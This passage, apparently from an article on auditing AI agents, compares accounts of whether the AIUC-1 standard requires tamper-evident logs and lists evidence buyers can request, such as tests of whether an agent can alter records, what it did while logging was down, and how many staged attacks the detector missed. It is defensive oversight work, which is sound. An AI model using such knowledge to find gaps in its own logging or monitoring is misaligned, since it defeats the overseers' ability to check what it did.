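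AIUC-1 is a private certification standard for AI agents, and published accounts differ on whether it requires tamper-evident logs. Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source recorder for agents, says in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that it now does. But in the copy of the standard on myctrl.tools (*Log model activity*), logging is mandatory and integrity protection is "supplemental". AERF gives the integrity control a different number, so the text may have changed between versions. AERF also describes a control for monitoring agents' service calls and login attempts, and MCP Shield reports that a second-quarter 2026 update made monitoring of third-party access mandatory. A buyer who needs tamper-evident logs should ask which version a vendor's certificate covers and whether the assessor checked the integrity control.

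The typical evidence listed at myctrl.tools includes screenshots of log settings. A screenshot can show that a lock was on that day, but not that the lock stopped anyone from deleting a record.

### Evidence to request

A customer, an insurer or a manager who can't run the tests should ask for:

- the list of credentials the agent could obtain, with the log account's response to each attempt to change a record;
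- the alert from the last recorder test, and a record of what the agent did while logging was down;
- the four times from each recent test with an unlisted destination;
- one day's comparison of the action log and the proxy's records, including the planted differences;
- the verification results for an old day that the person asking has chosen, with the record count and latest hash sent directly by the witness;
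- the report on the last night drill, including what went wrong and who fixed it;
- the number of different staged attacks, how many of them the rules' designers had already seen, and how many the detector missed;
- the dates of all changes to the model, harness, proxy and alert rules since these tests, because a change can make an earlier result invalid.
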